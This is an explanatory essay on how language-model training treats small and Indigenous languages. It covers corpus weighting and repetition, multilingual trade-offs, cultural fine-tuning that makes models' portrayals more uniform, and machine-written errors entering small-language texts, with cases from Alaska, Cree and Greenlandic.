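A million tokens is a realistic amount of text for a small language. *MADLAD-400* (2023), a web collection covering over 400 languages, has 7.2 million characters of cleaned text in Mam, a Maya language with hundreds of thousands of speakers, and 4.4 million in Huallaga Huánuco Quechua. Both have less text than Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, which has 7.8 million characters. The Mam and Quechua texts are roughly one or two million tokens each.

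An exponent of 0.3 is common in research, though usually in much shorter runs. Some developers avoid extreme repetition with UniMax, which limits the number of passes over any one language's text and divides the remaining training evenly among the larger languages. With a limit of six passes, the million-token language would get 0.0006 per cent of a trillion-token run.

### Why models memorise repeated text

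On the first few passes over a small corpus, a model gets better at predicting the next token by learning patterns that recur in many sentences, such as which endings go with which verbs. These patterns also help it predict sentences it hasn't seen. Once it has learned most of them, it improves on the corpus mainly by memorising particular sentences. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text in the same language starts to rise, which is called overfitting.

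Chang and colleagues trained small single-language models for 350 languages. With five megabytes of text, or about a million tokens, more than ten passes often caused overfitting, but ten passes weren't enough to teach a model to write grammatical sentences. The English model trained on five megabytes continued "Goldfish are" with "a few years of the most of the most of the most". Grammatical sentences began to appear at 100 megabytes. With a gigabyte, the model wrote that goldfish are "a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is wrong because goldfish live in fresh water.

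The text a model memorises in a small language is often scripture. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web dataset covering 1,868 language-script pairs, found that in 70 per cent of them more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model trained on such a corpus thousands of times over might be able to recite a gospel in the language but still be unable to write an email in it.

### How many passes help

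Repetition does less harm when the model also trains on plenty of new text in another language. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models to measure this effect. In their main experiments, they limited German to between 50 million and one billion tokens, mixed it with unlimited English, and varied the German share. Earlier research on repeating a whole dataset found that about four passes were nearly as good as new text. In the mixtures, the best number of passes over the German text rose as training went on and reached 15 to 20. French and Swahili gave similar results.

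The number of passes determined when overfitting began. The same share of training could therefore be safe for a large corpus and harmful for a small one. In their formula, *r* passes over a corpus are worth as much as this many passes over new text:

1 + c(1 − e^(−(r−1)/c))

The constant *c* comes from fitting the formula to the results. If *c* were 15 (an invented value), 4 passes would be worth 3.7, 20 would be worth 11.8, and 13,900 would be worth 16. Almost all the training on the smallest language in the table's bottom row would be wasted. The full formula adds a penalty that grows with the small language's share.

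It is uncertain how well 15 to 20 passes would suit an Indigenous language in a commercial assistant. The smallest language corpus in the study had 50 million tokens, and the largest model in the language experiments had 539 million parameters. Larger models overfitted after fewer passes, although they still achieved lower losses than smaller ones. Smaller corpora benefited from more passes. The best number was about 30 for two English collections of 20 million and 100 million tokens. Nothing in these results suggests that thousands of passes would help.

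In a test that sorted English web pages by quality, training on new, slightly worse text worked better than repeating the best text. A model trained repeatedly on the top 1 per cent of pages reached a loss of 2.80, while one trained on a broader band just below it reached 2.33 (lower is better). Small languages may not have this extra text. According to *FineWeb2*, pages that a program labels as a small language are often in a larger related language, which can make up more than 90 per cent of the supposed corpus. Loosening the quality filter could therefore add mostly text in the wrong language.

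A weight chosen from small trial runs can also work badly in the full run. If a developer gives a million-token corpus 0.1 per cent of a one-billion-token trial, the model reads it once. In a full run of a trillion tokens, the same weight means 1,000 passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that this difference in repetition is a major reason why mixtures chosen in small experiments turn out badly in large ones. It suggests matching the number of passes in the trial to the number in the full run.

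### Do more languages make a model worse?

One reason for developers not to give small languages more weight is the curse of multilinguality. Languages share a model's limited capacity, so adding more of them can make the model worse at those it already handled.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the number of languages is not the main cause of worse performance. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40 per cent of them English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages were given more weight (α of about 0.3), the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and losses in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1.

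They say the problem arises because a model can absorb only so much text, however many languages it covers, and because upweighting the smallest languages brings in more of the noisy text that makes up their corpora. They recommend cleaning and expanding that text rather than balancing each language's share of the training data.

The result with natural proportions offers small languages limited reassurance, because the 400th-largest language has so little text that adding it at its natural share hardly changes the training data. Adding it does no harm, but the model also learns little of the language. Noise is a plausible explanation for the damage from upweighting, but upweighting also repeats the smallest corpora more often, so repetition could account for some of the damage.

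*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) tested this trade-off by comparing α of about 0.7 with α of about 0.3, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The stronger upweighting lowered perplexity in the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22 but raised it in one large language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they decided not to upweight the small ones. Timing may matter too. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, gained more from better text in the last stage of training than from repeating its low-resource languages.

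A larger model can reduce the conflict. In *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs, the loss in a language depends on the number of languages *K*, the model's size *N* and the tokens *D* in that language:

loss = L₀ + A·K^0.11 / N^a + B·K^−0.04 / D^b

L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid, and A, B, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The exponent 0.11 means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. The exponent −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from the others. To serve four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total, which is 32 per cent fewer per language. This takes about 3.8 times as much compute.

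These figures are for a case where every language gets an equal share and has enough text to fill it. The formula doesn't account for repetition, so it can't be used to estimate how large a model would need to be to learn Mam from a million tokens. In the study's single-language experiments, returns diminished even for Hindi and Swahili after many passes over the same text.

A model's capacity can also grow without a matching rise in computing. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, expanded training from 12 languages to 200. This raised the loss for the original 12, but the rise was 83 per cent smaller with 32 experts than in an ordinary model. When they went from 50 languages to 200 and trained until the original 50 had recovered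 their average score, 32 of the 50 were still worse off. Recovering the average took 1.92 times the original computing, and recovering all 50 languages took 2.32 times. A company that reports an unchanged average may therefore have made its model worse in most of the languages it covers.

### What a small language gains from others

Longpre and colleagues measured which languages help each other by training models on two languages in equal parts. The second language helped if the model needed fewer than twice as many tokens as a single-language model to reach the same loss, and hurt if it needed more. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the remaining pairs among 38 languages.

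Language pairs that share a script or a family did better, and script mattered more, probably because languages with the same script share more tokens. Swedish and Norwegian help each other, as do Spanish and Catalan. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But when two languages were unrelated, often only one benefited, and Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language in the comparison. A developer can't assume that a larger neighbouring language will improve a small one just because people in the same region speak both.

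Training on a related language seems to matter most when a language has little text of its own. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on groups of mostly Slavic or Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian helped about equally until they took up more than half the training data. Beyond that, less text was left for the smaller languages, and Russian helped slightly more. A mixture of the two worked best. Many Indigenous languages have no large related language to train on.

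A model gains more than grammar from training on another language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) limited Arabic to 200 million tokens and compared training on Arabic alone with training on Arabic and English. Adding English improved prediction loss as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would have. On school science questions in Arabic, the improvement was equivalent to having up to 13 times as much. The largest model answered 33.6 per cent of the questions correctly after training on Arabic alone and 41.4 per cent with English added, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

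They attribute this to facts in the English text that were missing from the Arabic. Learning facts from English is useful for science but could be a problem for culture. A model that learns Mam grammar from Mam text and most of its facts from English and Spanish could describe Mam life in good Mam but from an outsider's point of view. The study didn't test this.

The most relevant result for an Indigenous language comes from *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025), which continued pretraining small English models on either one or all of 12 other languages, with at most six passes over the data. Northern Sámi had the least text of the 12, at 74.9 million tokens, and benefited most consistently from training alongside the others. Those languages included its relatives Finnish and Estonian, though the study didn't test whether those two caused the benefit.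 The resulting models, with 180 million or 572 million parameters, matched or beat general multilingual models of 4 billion parameters at Northern Sámi grammar and prediction.

Continued pretraining lets a developer give a small language a large share of a short, separate run instead of a tiny share of a huge one. But it produces a separate model, and the resulting models were too small to serve as general assistants. They also became somewhat worse at English.

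### What weighting can do for a million tokens

Moderate upweighting is worth doing. If 20 passes are about right, a million-token corpus should take up 0.002 per cent of a trillion-token run, which is 20 times its natural share and barely affects the other languages. The Northern Sámi corpus could take up 0.15 per cent. To fill 1 per cent without exceeding 20 passes, a language would need 500 million tokens. Beyond the useful number of passes, a small language needs more text, written by its speakers or by machines, though machine-written text has its own problems.

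None of these studies measured how a model portrays a people. Most measured prediction loss, and some added tests of grammar, reasoning or school knowledge. Dag and colleagues state that they did not evaluate bias, and *FineWeb2* notes that its tests don't measure it either. A lower loss on Mam text shows that a model predicts that text better. If the text is mostly scripture, this is little evidence of how the model would describe a Mam wedding.

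To improve English answers about a people, a developer could instead give more weight to what its members have written in any language, such as Sámi journalism in Norwegian. Sedova and colleagues found much the same limits on repeating data for mathematics and scientific papers as for languages, so those limits would presumably apply here too. The developer would first have to find out who wrote what, and get consent for material that requires it.

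Testing whether the extra weight changes how a model portrays a people would require two models that differ only in the weight given to that people's writing in pretraining, with members of that people judging the answers. The models in most of these experiments are probably too small to write answers worth judging, so a developer would have to be willing to train a larger model twice.

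## Does fine-tuning on cultural data make portrayals truer or more uniform?

Cultural fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data about particular cultures. It costs far less than pretraining a large model twice to test whether giving cultural data extra weight improves a portrayal, which few developers will do. Studies usually report that fine-tuning moves the model's answers closer to those of real people. Several studies from 2026 found that it also makes the answers more alike.

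### From a survey to training examples

Much of the training data comes from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave asked 93,728 people in 64 countries about religion, trust, politics and family. To turn one person's answer into a training example, researchers write a short persona from the survey records, add the question, and use the answer as the correct reply. An example might describe a married 45-year-old woman from La Paz and ask how much she trusts people of another nationality, with "3" ("not very much") as the correct reply.

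Some methods instead use one answer per question for a whole country. CultureLLM (2024) derives that answer from the country's survey results and pairs it with many rewordings of the question. Researchers can also build training examples from descriptions of customs. If people in a country don't open gifts in front of the giver, an example might describe a birthday party and ask what the host should do with a present.

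Many of these projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. With about a thousand examples, this can take less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

### How a score can reward erasure

The simplest way to score a fine-tuned model is to count how often its answer for a persona matches the real person's answer. Suppose 80 per cent of a population answers A and 20 per cent answers B, and nothing in the personas shows who answers which. A model that always answers A matches 80 per cent of people. A model that answers in the true proportions matches only 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The second model reproduces the population's split exactly but scores 12 percentage points lower than the first, which never gives the minority's answer.

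A score that compares whole distributions would reverse their ranking. The usual training loss is also lowest when the model matches the true proportions, but a developer can lose those proportions by training only on the most common answer or by setting the finished model to always give its most likely answer (greedy decoding).

A model can match many real survey answers without reproducing the variety of opinion within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on 10,000 survey answers from twelve countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question would match 52.6 per cent of them, about the same as GPT-4o. The best fine-tuned model matched 57.9 per cent. Giving each country's most common answer to each question would do better, at 63.2 per cent, although this calculation used the test answers themselves.

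### Six models before and after

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured variety as well as accuracy. They fine-tuned six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China and New Zealand. They then tested the models on 80 people per country, using 31 questions, each worded three ways.

The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answers and real people's, with partial credit for near misses. On a question with *k* ordered options, two answers *d* steps apart have a similarity of 1 − *d* / (*k* − 1), so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of two thirds. Diversity is 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries. Both scores are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

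Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, with gains ranging from 1.7 points for Gemma 2 to 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity fell below 11 in all of them, compared with 37.9 among real people.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question, before | Options used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
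| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

When the researchers left American and Australian answers out of the training data, Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5. Gemma then gave nearly the same answers for a Nigerian persona as for a Chinese one.

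Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to models settling on the majority's answer. With the full training data, five of the six models gave the most common human answer more often than people did. But the models sometimes settled on a different answer. Nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much" when asked about people of another nationality, while 53.8 per cent of people chose "trust somewhat". The researchers see the models' choice as a cautious middle option close to most people's answers. However, "trust somewhat" would have scored higher, because an option chosen by more than half of people always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

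They also warn that fine-tuning harms groups that models already represent poorly, citing the Nigerian group with the lowest alignment, but their results for this group are mixed. With the full training data, its alignment rose in three models and fell in three, one of them only slightly. It fell in all six when the American and Australian answers were left out, which is odd if Western data was crowding out Nigerian views.

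To explain this, the researchers propose that training favours simple solutions, so fine-tuning leads the model to represent all cultures in only a small part of its internal space. To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than a tenth of the neurons active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards, and in most models there were less than half as many newly active neurons as there were in the original set. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish the cause.

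### How much comes from always picking the likeliest answer?

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a model that had learned an 80/20 split between answers A and B would still choose A every time. Real people of the same age, sex and education disagree, so a model run this way couldn't be expected to match human diversity from the personas alone. Greedy decoding doesn't by itself explain the drop in diversity after fine-tuning, because the original models used it too and gave more varied answers. But some of the variety lost may have been arbitrary.

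Ziaei checked whether more random sampling brings the variety back, dividing the spread (standard deviation) of a model's answers to each question in each country by the spread of people's answers. The most accurate model, with 70 billion parameters, showed 50 per cent of the human spread overall, with 70 to 87 per cent in rich Western countries and 11 per cent in Nigeria. Sampling from the model's full range of probabilities raised the overall figure only to 51 per cent, so the minority answers had almost no probability left.

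Much of the spread had disappeared before any cultural fine-tuning. The pretrained Llama model that this one was built on had a spread of 1.22, which is more than people have. General instruction training cut the spread to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one point.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can also restore variety. It measured how often two answers to the same prompt agree. In the 80/20 population, two random people agree 68 per cent of the time. Two answers from a model that always answers A agree 100 per cent of the time, or 1.47 times as often. Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models tested had agreement rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After training on enough individual survey answers, all four came close to the human rate on three surveys, including the World Values Survey.

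The paper also proves a limit on how flat a model can be:

|agreement in the model − agreement among people| ≤ √KL

KL divergence is the extra loss a model has compared with a perfect predictor of people's answers. If it is small, the model's answers must be about as varied as people's. Making it that small requires enough data, and Zhang and colleagues' 20 people per country may be too few. A model can also match people's rate of agreement and still misrepresent their opinions. If 80 per cent of people choose A and the rest choose B, two people's answers match 68 per cent of the time, and so do two answers from a model that chooses B 80 per cent of the time and A otherwise.

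The training method may explain why Ziaei's result was different. Ziaei tried random sampling only on models fine-tuned with preference training, while the models that recovered their variety learned directly from individual answers.

### Profile labels and conversations

Even without fine-tuning, a model can portray people as more uniform than they are when a developer puts a user's profile in the prompt. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, the profiles of 1,000 survey respondents and asked 55 questions about values. The profiles listed details such as age, education, occupation and continent. They counted how often the model's answers for a person were closer to the centre of that person's group than the person's own answers were. When they used another group member's answers in place of the model's, those answers were closer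 to the centre about half the time.

With profiles, the models pulled 66.2 per cent of people towards the centre on average, and GPT-5.1 did so for 80.8 per cent. Profiles also made the answers more accurate in five of the seven models. In each of two model families, the larger model pulled people towards the centre more than the smaller one did, so a bigger model may not solve the problem.

The researchers then replaced the profiles with conversations in which a simulated user with the same profile asked for career or investment advice. The average fell to 43.8 per cent, and GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4 per cent. When they tried 80 real conversations on four models, the answers moved away from the group's centre in all four, though one model's change was small enough to be chance.

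Zhong and colleagues conclude that labels trigger stereotypes and that conversation partly counters them. But a good guess based on a few facts about someone should also be close to the group's centre, because those facts don't show how the person differs from the group, so a rate above one half is weak evidence of stereotyping. Moving away from the centre also doesn't necessarily bring an answer closer to the person. GPT-5.1's answers correlated with people's own answers at 0.58 with no information about them, 0.61 with a profile, and only 0.54 and 0.57 after the two kinds of conversation. Conversation did better than no information in just three of the seven models.

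### Learning a country's customs

Training on customs instead of survey answers has a different side effect. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, to write situations set in 75 countries. They fine-tuned three models on situations from 67 of the countries, with target answers written by another model. They then tested how the models responded to prompts containing a false claim about a custom. For example, according to the guide, people in Indonesia set a wrapped present aside to open later, but the false claim is that they open it immediately.

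The table shows how often the models' written advice agreed with the guide. Each cell gives the result before fine-tuning, after training on customs alone, and after training that also included prompts with true and false claims.

| Model | Only the country named | False claim added | True claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% / 70% / 70% | 17% / 6% / 85% | 93% / 100% / 87% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% / 74% / 72% | 17% / 4% / 88% | 94% / 100% / 89% |
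| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74% / 78% / 77% | 41% / 15% / 92% | 95% / 100% / 90% |

Training on customs alone increased the models' knowledge of each country but made them more likely to repeat false claims from the prompt. The models mostly still contained the correct information. In the untuned models, blocking the false claim internally usually restored the correct answer they had given without it. The untuned models were most likely to repeat a false claim when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. Developers who add retrieved documents to prompts may therefore be introducing errors in the form that models are most likely to repeat.

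Training on false claims along with corrections fixed most of this, including for eight countries not in the training data. But it also made the models follow true claims somewhat less often.

A bigger problem for small peoples is that "true" here means matching a guide to the whole country. If a user from one of Indonesia's minority peoples correctly said that their community opens presents immediately, the retrained model could tell them they were wrong. Arif and colleagues themselves warn that such a model could dismiss people who describe real customs of their own community.

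### Helping one group at another's expense

Fine-tuning can improve answers for the group it targets. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) identified the five demographic groups that each of two models represented worst, and trained each model on those groups' most common answers to non-religious survey questions. They then tested the models on a question about how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, all five groups were American, and the error for them fell by 16.8 per cent.

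The error for Chinese personas rose by 50.2 per cent on average. The training pushed answers upwards for everyone, while about half of Chinese respondents answer 1. After training, the five groups that Bielik represented worst were all older Chinese people. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, became less accurate for four of the five groups the training was meant to help. These results come from one question and three countries, but they suggest a developer who fine-tunes a model for one people should also check its answers about others.

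Training on richer data may work better than training on survey answers alone. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that training only on the World Values Survey could make models portray cultures' norms as more alike and interfere with factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text and short scenarios about social norms consistently made the portrayals more distinct, though effects on other tasks varied. More distinct portrayals aren't necessarily more accurate, and Wikipedia may describe a small people from an outsider's perspective. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training on simulated conversations in social situations brought several models' values closer to those of the target cultures.

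### Training targets that might keep variety

Some researchers have tried training models on the full range of answers instead of one correct answer. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) compared several such training targets on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. They divided survey respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and scored the model's answers to four questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust.

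In the table, a variation of 1 means the model's answers differ between groups as much as people's do. The last column is a rank correlation that shows whether the model's answers differ between the same groups as people's do, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. All figures are medians.

| Training target | Match with the average answer | Variation between groups | Whether the right groups differ |
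|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| One German answer per question | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| One Mexican answer per question | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Range of answers in each of 46 countries | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Range of answers in each of 22 US groups | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Training on one answer per question removed much of the variation. Training on each country's range of answers preserved it and brought the average answer closer to that of real people. But neither the original model nor any fine-tuned version came close to matching the differences to the right groups, so a model can produce a realistic amount of disagreement without having learned which groups disagree.

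The comparison favours the country data, which already contained the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries tested. The subgroup data came only from the United States, so its poor result shows that the training didn't carry over to other countries, not that training on subgroups fails in general.

Da Silva and colleagues also found the problem with single answers in a larger test of six open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Training on Mexican answers moved the models closer to the Mexican average, but the median score for reproducing variation among Mexican groups fell from 0.62 to 0.42.

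Rewarding a model for matching the range of human answers doesn't reliably make its answers more varied. When Ziaei tried this on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose by nine points but the spread of answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 of the human level, the lowest in the study. Ziaei also mixed a fine-tuned model's answers with those of an unaligned one, which raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62, but the spread for Nigeria reached only 0.36.

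Another option is to train separate components for groups whose values conflict, so that the model doesn't average those values. *CuMA* (2026) describes a model with several small adapters and a router that chooses between them based on a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". Because the router treats similar descriptions alike, it can handle groups that were not in the training data, but it might also send a Sámi Lutheran to the adapter for Norwegian Lutherans.

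### From countries to peoples

None of these studies tested answers about an Indigenous people. Zhang and colleagues included New Zealand and Bolivia, but their personas didn't give ethnicity, so even if some of the 20 New Zealanders in the training data were Māori, the model couldn't learn which answers were theirs. The personas in the other survey studies also left out ethnicity.

Survey answers are also a poor guide to how an assistant writes. A model might report a realistic range of Sámi opinion on religion and still put the same grandmother character in every story about a Sámi nurse. Arif and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, their models picked the right behaviour from two options in 76 to 87 per cent of cases when told the country, but gave the right advice in open-ended answers in only 58 to 75 per cent. The fine-tuned models were all open and had at most 70 billion parameters,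 so it is uncertain whether the strongest models would lose as much variety.

The most promising training data for a small culture is probably a collection of answers from many of its members, with each answer kept as a separate example. For open requests, such as a story about a nurse, the collection would need several different good stories, including ones that some members dislike. Training on a version that everyone had agreed on would again teach the model a single answer.

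None of these studies did this with a small people, and doing so would take a fair number of participants. If 50 randomly chosen members answer a question, a view held by one member in 20 still has about an 8 per cent chance of not appearing. Keeping individual answers also creates a privacy problem that national surveys mostly avoid, because neighbours in a community of a few hundred may recognise who gave an unusual answer.

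## What machine-written text does to a small language

A people of a few hundred may not have 50 members with the time to write separate answers for a company. A language model can write thousands of answers and translate thousands of web pages overnight, which makes machine-written text a tempting substitute. In a small language, that text can quickly become a large part of the next model's training data.

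The damage can then build up in a loop. A model trained on little Greenlandic writes Greenlandic full of errors, and someone who can't read it publishes it as an encyclopedia article or a phrasebook. A web crawler collects the page. The language filter may well let it through, because invented words with Greenlandic endings resemble Greenlandic to a program that identifies languages by strings of letters. The next model learns the errors as if speakers had written them. People learning Greenlandic can also pick up the errors from the page and repeat them in their own writing.

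Reporters and linguists have produced good evidence that machine-written text containing errors is being published in small languages. Nobody seems to have traced a particular error from a published page into a later model, though there is some evidence that training on bad pages makes models worse.

### The same 2,000 pages in different languages

Suppose 2,000 faulty articles are added to one edition of Wikipedia, and all its existing articles are sound. The English edition has about seven million articles, and the North Sámi edition about 8,000. The last column is for a reader who picks ten articles at random.

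| Articles already there | Share that is now faulty | Chance that ten articles include a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

It would take 1.75 million new faulty articles to make 20 per cent of the English Wikipedia faulty. Counting articles also understates the problem, because those in small editions tend to be short. North Sámi articles average about 50 words. If 2,000 faulty articles of 200 words each were added, they would contain 400,000 words, roughly as many as the whole edition had before, and about half the text would be faulty.

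Upweighting makes this worse. A developer who shows the model a small corpus 20 times also shows it every error 20 times.

English also has more people to clean up machine-written text. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models, with an exception for translations from other editions. It has thousands of volunteers who can spot violations, while a small edition may have only one.

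### The disaster forms in Alaska

The best-known case of unreadable text in Indigenous languages may not have involved AI. After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate information on applying for aid. KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023) reported that speakers of Yup'ik and Iñupiaq couldn't understand the translations. One Yup'ik version of a news release read "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain" where the original named the state news desk.

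Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska's languages, recognised whole phrases from a 1940s Soviet collection of folklore from the Russian Far East. He told High Country News that someone had copied them word for word. A pamphlet meant to be in Iñupiaq used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't read it either.

The June 2026 paper by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine describes these documents as "believed to be AI-translated". The reporting doesn't support that description of the Yup'ik text. Copying from a book explains the phrases Holton found, and the documents were circulating by October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The pamphlet is harder to explain, and the company's chief executive declined to tell KYUK how the mistakes happened.

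The case is still relevant because machine-written text could get through the same way. The agency's staff couldn't read what they had bought. One spokesman thought the Iñupiaq looked "hieroglyphic", but the documents went to at least two radio stations and two newspapers anyway. The company later refunded the $3,385 it had billed for the two languages.

After another storm, Typhoon Halong, in October 2025, High Country News found that Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that advertises a mix of AI and human translation, was looking for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators to work with a computer-assisted tool. FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to hire Prisma in Alaska, but said it now uses only Alaska-based vendors for these languages and has a second person review every translation. That reviewer would catch nonsense as easily if it came from a machine as if it came from a folklore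 collection.

### Cree books by an author nobody could find

Amazon listed *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* for sale under the name Thomas Bear, whose biography called him a distinguished expert in the language. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, the Cree instructor Kevin Lewis had never heard of Bear and found that most words in the sample were mistranslated or made up. The book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all". The title was also a warning sign, because Cree mostly uses verbs where English uses adjectives.

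Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN asked about them. A few similar titles stayed on sale, and an Ojibwe series that had become unavailable returned under new listings.

In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, Arppe (2024) checked sample pages from the Cree series word by word. Of the eight verbs listed as most frequent, five were entirely wrong, two were near misses and one was roughly right. Three of seven nouns were entirely wrong, including *amisk*, which means "beaver" but appeared as "time". The example sentences put Cree words together without Cree grammar.

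Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, had feared that someone had scraped his laboratory's dictionary, but the entries didn't look scraped. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar gibberish, which changed from one request to the next. ChatGPT gave *kīhkīw* as "to sing" in a list of verbs and as "big" in a list of adjectives. It gave *mīcisow*, which is about eating a meal, as "to eat" and later as "good".

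This makes AI a likely source of the books but doesn't prove it. APTN ran the introduction through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100 per cent machine-written, but these detectors are unreliable. Whoever wrote the books, a beginner has no way to tell that *amisk* doesn't mean "time", whereas a learner of French could compare a book this bad with many others.

### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia is one of the first places developers look for text in a small language. On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia Language Committee, the body that decides which editions open and close, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator,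 who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it.

Another reason was the lack of local support. In two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed, out of roughly 60,000 speakers, and attitudes to the project in Greenland seemed negative. The edition was failing as a community even without the machine text, which left it open to people who couldn't write the language. The Committee sent the remaining content to the Incubator, where new editions develop before they get their own site.

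Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 MIT report, describes a possible "doom loop" in which scraped nonsense makes the next machine translator unreliable too. It also notes that Danish still dominates Greenland's administration and higher education. A better Wikipedia would therefore not have stopped Greenlandic from losing ground there.

Wikipedia rarely closes a language edition. By its own count, it had 345 active editions and 16 closed ones in June 2026. New editions still open. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the edition in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, gained official status in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. The edition was dormant for much of that time, until a group recruited and trained people to write it.

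Many editions fall between these two. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how Wikipedia's language editions frame the same subjects, flagged articles that began in Wikipedia's translation tool or that accounts with bot-like names had created or mostly edited. It flagged 13 per cent of the 889 articles it checked, and 42 per cent of those in Swahili (44 of 106). A flagged article isn't necessarily bad, since a fluent writer may have corrected the translation. Leaving the flagged articles out hardly changed the study's results.

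*Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites earlier work in which models trained on articles by bots or template translation did worse than models trained on articles by people. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) ran every non-English edition through the kind of filter that developers use on messy web pages. The filter removed a large share of the text, including placeholder articles, text in the wrong language and a lot of bot output. Models trained on the remaining text mostly matched or beat models trained on everything, and the worst editions gained most. Filtering can therefore remove a good deal of bad text in a small language without making the model worse, but it only helps if the filter can tell bad text from unusual text, such as a transcript of an elder's story.

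### Model collapse

In the extreme version of this loop, which researchers call model collapse, each model trains on the output of the one before. The text becomes less varied and eventually worse, and whatever was rare in it disappears first.

A simplified calculation shows how a language can lose words when one model trains on another's text. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words of a language, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates *N* words of training text for its successor. The chance that the word never appears in that text is about e^(−*N*/10,000), which is 37 per cent for 10,000 words and about one in 22,000 for 100,000 words. If each model trains only on the previous model's text, no later model can learn a missing word. A language with a small corpus loses words faster, and a language like Yup'ik, where a large share of words occur only once, has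 more words at risk.

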